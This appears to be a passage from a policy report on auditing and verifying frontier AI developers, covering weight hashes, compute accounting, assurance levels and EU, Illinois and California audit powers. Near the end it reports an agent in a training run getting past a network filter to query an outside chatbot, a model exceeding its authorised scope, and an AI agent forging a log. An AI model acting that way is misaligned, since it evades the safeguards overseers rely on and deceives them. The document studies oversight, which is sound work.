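A tester can also hash a model's weights, and a regulator can compare that hash with one computed from the weights on the developer's servers. The comparison is useful because outsiders who test a model before its release typically receive a development version, as Hurel and colleagues note. Computing a hash takes little effort, but arranging access to the servers is harder. The servers form a finite list, so inspectors could check them all or use the safeguards formula to choose the size of a random sample.

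A matching file on a server does not prove that the server is using it. Some chips can produce a signed statement of the software they have loaded, but inspectors must trust the chip's manufacturer and check that the statement covers the weights.

People without access to the servers can only compare the model's answers, which may reveal very little. In 2025, a bug in Epoch AI's software ran GPT-5 at medium reasoning when high was intended. GPT-5 scored 27% on high and 25% on medium, a difference of about six problems out of 290, which could easily be due to chance. A hash of the weights would probably not have revealed the mistake, because the error was in a setting. Inspectors therefore need to compare the settings, standing instructions and filters as well as the weights.

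### Accounting for chips and training runs

A developer could pass all these checks on its declared models and still have an undeclared one. Compute accounting is a way to look for it. The number of chips and the hours they ran give the total computing capacity, and the developer's records of training, research and customer use should account for all of it.

The method resembles the IAEA's uranium balance in South Africa and has the same weakness. If a developer has 100,000 chips and its records are accurate to within 5%, the work of 5,000 chips could go unnoticed, which over several months could be enough to train a large model. The balance also depends on a complete list of chips, including rented ones. Purchase records and electricity bills can help, because suppliers hold copies.

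The bookkeeping should be fairly cheap, because a developer already has to schedule work on its chips. Inspecting data centres would cost more and could expose trade secrets. Hurel and colleagues include computing infrastructure among the six types of access they assess for security risks.

Even a perfect balance would show only how much computing took place, not what the models learned from it. When Anthropic accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, the runs presumably used chips and electricity like any others. Somebody had to examine the training itself to find that mistake.

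## What regulators can demand of AI developers

In 2026, developers mostly decided for themselves whether outsiders could examine their training runs. OpenAI invited its outside investigators, and Anthropic negotiated its agreement with METR. Governments are now acquiring powers of their own, but the laws differ widely in who does the checking and how far they can look beyond the developer's own files.

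### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for such checks. It defines a frontier AI audit as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers models no more than a year behind the best.

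They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead. The developer may be running a riskier model internally, or may loosen a filter after the audit. An auditor who sees only the best-known product has an incomplete sampling frame.

Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The last column gives their January 2026 estimate of when each level would be achievable.

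| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor takes on trust | Achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | Already |
| AAL-2 | Some internal activity of key models, samples of logs, internal documents, staff interviews | Months at least | The sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
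| AAL-3 | Full access to all models, detailed logs, authority to examine anything | Several years | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, checks of the chips themselves, inspections at short notice | Continuous | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time of writing and AAL-4 infeasible, and their dates for both levels assumed large investments soon. They very roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

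Real investigations don't fit the scale exactly. The team at OpenAI read full transcripts but had only six days and could not run the main model. METR's agreement with Anthropic, which initially lasts eight weeks, comes closer to AAL-2.

### Samples and trust in the proposal

At AAL-2, auditors use the developer's documents as a guide but rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the developer's tests to see whether staff carried them out as described. They also check that the model they are testing is the one the public uses. These checks should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results.

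However, the description of AAL-2 doesn't specify who draws the samples, how large they should be or which findings should lead to larger ones. Elsewhere Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be free to choose their methods and widen their inquiry as problems emerge, so the auditor would decide when to expand the sample, as at Millstone. They propose random sampling of logs mainly for the highest levels, as one way to detect withheld information. A small sample would probably have missed the rare break-ins of 2026, though. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

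A more basic criticism is that the two recommended levels assume an honest company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that these audits may catch errors but are less likely to catch fraud. If a regulator already has reason to think that a developer has falsified its records, it cannot assume honesty, as an AAL-2 audit does. It would need at least some methods from the higher levels, such as logs that the developer cannot alter.

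The proposal also lets a company fix problems before the auditor publishes. This helps safety, but outsiders may never learn how many problems there were. At Millstone, by contrast, the verifier posted each finding on a public website within days. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could carry out or support these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Their experience makes the proposal better informed, but they are not neutral about whether more auditing is needed.

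### The European Union chooses its own experts

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the broadest powers of any law discussed here. *Article 91* of the act lets the Commission request a developer's safety documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance.

Under *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, either to assess compliance when the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. The first ground could be hard to use in a case of fraud, because a false file can look complete, as Chubu's did. The second doesn't require the file to be inadequate, so it may be more useful against a developer whose false records are convincing.

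The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission decides what to examine and can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, at any level of access the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions.

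The Commission can do this work itself or appoint outside experts. It chooses them through a public call, from a standing list or from its scientific panel, and considers any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer may object that an expert lacks independence, but cannot choose the expert. This arrangement is stricter than the one at Millstone, where the company proposed the verifier and the NRC approved it.

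Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It covers developers that refuse access or supply "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", but only if they act intentionally or negligently. A developer that passed on a log forged by its own AI agent might therefore escape a fine if it had taken reasonable care to protect the log. The Commission can also reopen a case it closed on the basis of misleading information.

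These powers have gaps. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions interviewing employees, who often know what is missing from the files. For models that were on the market before August 2025, the powers don't apply until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### Illinois requires an audit, but the developer hires the auditor

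In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the first American state law to require independent audits of the largest frontier developers. Each developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and must assess the company's internal controls.

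Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes an audit of compliance with all the act's requirements. DLA Piper (2026) says it covers only the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. On the narrower reading, the auditor mainly checks whether a company keeps its own promises, which are easy to keep if they are vague. At Diablo Canyon, the verifiers could at least compare the design with criteria in a licence application that the NRC had reviewed.

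According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It is less clear whether "materials" includes access to run the model or test a server. That access would matter a great deal if the documents were wrong.

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other apart from the fee, which cannot depend on the results. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they want alternatives to having the audited company pay.

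The public gets only a "high-level summary" of the report, which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers must also run an anonymous reporting process, and that employees can use a hotline at the state attorney general's office. These channels may prove as useful as the audit, since a tip from outside the company exposed the fraud at Hamaoka when the regulator's own review had not.

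Only the Illinois attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. The formula for deterring nuclear diversion shows why the amount matters. Suppose a developer gains $10 million by making a false statement that lets it release a model earlier. If a $1 million penalty is the only cost of getting caught, the chance of detection must exceed 10/(10 + 1), or 91%, to deter the false statement. If the penalty is $600 million, the European maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the threshold falls to 1.6%. Lost customers and lawsuits would add to the cost in both cases, and the European Commission need not impose the maximum. Still, the Illinois penalty alone is a weak deterrent for a large company.

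### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that neither law requires an independent audit, so the developer decides what outsiders see unless the state investigates.

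In September 2026 California added two laws about auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up, by January 2028, a system for approving "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI risks. But under its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit. The developer chooses the organisation and can pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending organisations, including for material misrepresentations in audit reports.

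Starting in 2029, the second law, AB 1405, bars anyone from selling certain AI audits without registering with the state. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must sign and date a statement that they followed the law. The state can remove violators from the register and refer them to the attorney general. The two laws may make auditors more trustworthy, but they don't give auditors the right to enter a company without its consent.

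The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker still. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported, so the companies presumably choose their auditors and agree with them on what to check. A false statement to an auditor might break other laws, but the accord itself provides no penalty.

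### Who could order a full check

The European Commission has the clearest power to compel a full check, such as reviewing every transcript from a safety test or confirming that every server runs the model the developer tested. It could request the transcripts under Article 91 and inspect the servers under Article 92, provided that it gives its reasons and the access suits the purpose of the evaluation.

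In Illinois the auditor could ask for all the transcripts, but would have to argue that they were reasonably necessary for the audit. A developer could reply that a sample was enough. The act directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which probably support the developer's position, since financial auditors routinely use samples. An auditor with a good reason to distrust the transcripts, such as a forged entry, would have a much stronger case for seeing all of them.

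Whether a regulator asks for a sample or for everything, its request has to cover all the relevant kinds of records. A demand for all transcripts from cybersecurity tests would have left out much of what Anthropic searched in September 2026, including transcripts from training. The Commission could first ask for a complete list of test and training runs, then compare it with records of computing use.

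### Rejecting the developer's evidence

A regulator could also refuse to rely on samples, or on any evidence the developer selected. The FDA can do this effectively because a company cannot sell a new drug without its approval. An AI developer generally needs no approval to release a model, so rejecting its evidence doesn't by itself keep the model off the market.

The European Commission could declare a developer's information insufficient, which would allow it to run its own evaluation, but it would then have to find any problem itself. Under the FDA's policy for untrustworthy companies, the company has to prove that its data are sound.

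An auditor in Illinois could refuse to conclude that the developer had complied. The auditor's report would probably embarrass the developer and might prompt the attorney general to act, but the model would stay on sale. In California, SB 813 makes an audit under an approved standard relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. A court could therefore give little weight to an audit that relied on transcripts the developer had picked.

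Customers may have more influence than some regulators. A government department or hospital can refuse to buy a model unless an auditor has drawn the sample. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public purchasing for this reason, but concede that some developers sell nothing to governments.

### Re-licensing without a licence

Regulators don't license AI developers, so they have no licence to suspend or reopen. The nearest equivalent is in *Article 93* of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the act and that there is a risk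 of serious damage.

The Commission can also make a developer's own safety commitments binding, as the NRC did with the operator's promise at Millstone. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

A reactor without a licence cannot run, but a developer whose model is withdrawn from sale may go on using it internally or selling it outside Europe. People who have downloaded an open model can keep their copies. The break-ins of 2026 also happened during testing, which a sales ban would not necessarily stop. After an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require measures to reduce a systemic risk. These might include a pause in training, but the article doesn't mention one.

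The companies themselves decided to make the pauses that took place. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

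On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then announced a wider pause on training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models use tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

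These were costly steps, and a regulator might not have acted as fast. Millstone's operator also shut down its own reactors, but it needed a vote of the NRC's Commissioners to restart them. OpenAI set its own test for restarting, and the September incident came about three weeks after it resumed its largest run. An outsider with the power to delay the restart could have tried to get past the network filter before the run resumed.

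Embedded evaluators could provide some of that outside scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. An evaluator present every day might have connected the three warnings OpenAI received before the attack on Hugging Face. Embedded evaluators would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, such as William Forney at Byron, but Forney worked for the regulator and the company could not remove him. An evaluator invited by the company needs similar protection, and someone to report to who can order a halt.

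OpenAI has also proposed safety cases before training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. Since the model doesn't exist before training, the case can include little evidence about how it will behave. It can cover the network controls, the monitoring and who may stop the run, which are the things that failed in 2026. A safety case that the company approves itself is another compliance record, but requiring an independent body to accept it before training began would work much like a licence.

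### Secrets, auditors, speed and delay

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because an auditor with a copy of the weights is another target for thieves, and a leak could help criminals as well as competitors. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, or by using software that runs tests without revealing the model to the auditor or the questions to the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such software, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues. Another safeguard is to let each auditor see only part of the evidence, but the lead auditor may then be unable to put the parts together.

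There may also be too few auditors. Many people who understand these systems own shares in the companies that build them. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited only five developers for equal fees would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, combining specialists from several organisations and possibly setting a higher fee threshold for AI. The 2028 start date in Illinois gives auditors time to prepare, but a law requiring AAL-3 audits immediately would mostly produce bad ones.

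Models also change faster than auditors work. Anthropic published system cards for new models in May, June and July 2026, so an audit lasting several months could describe a model that customers had already stopped using. The proposal is to examine things that change slowly, such as management, about once a year, review each major release separately and monitor settings automatically. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the system changed significantly. This is sensible, though it makes checking the release process thoroughly more important than checking any one model thoroughly. The reviewers at Millstone similarly examined the procedures for changing the plant.

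Finally, checking delays products that people want. Suppose a delay costs D, a release has a chance p of containing a fault that would cause harm H, and the check finds the fault with probability q. If the developer can then fix it, the delay is worthwhile when

pqH > D

If p is 1% and q is 0.8, the harm (H) has to be more than 125 times the cost of the delay (D) to justify the check. That may rule out a long audit of a minor update, but not of a model that can break into other companies' systems. Nobody knows p or H precisely, so the formula won't settle many disputes. But the developer bears most of the cost of delay, while third parties such as Hugging Face bear much of the harm. A developer that weighs only its own costs will therefore check less than it should, even if it is honest.
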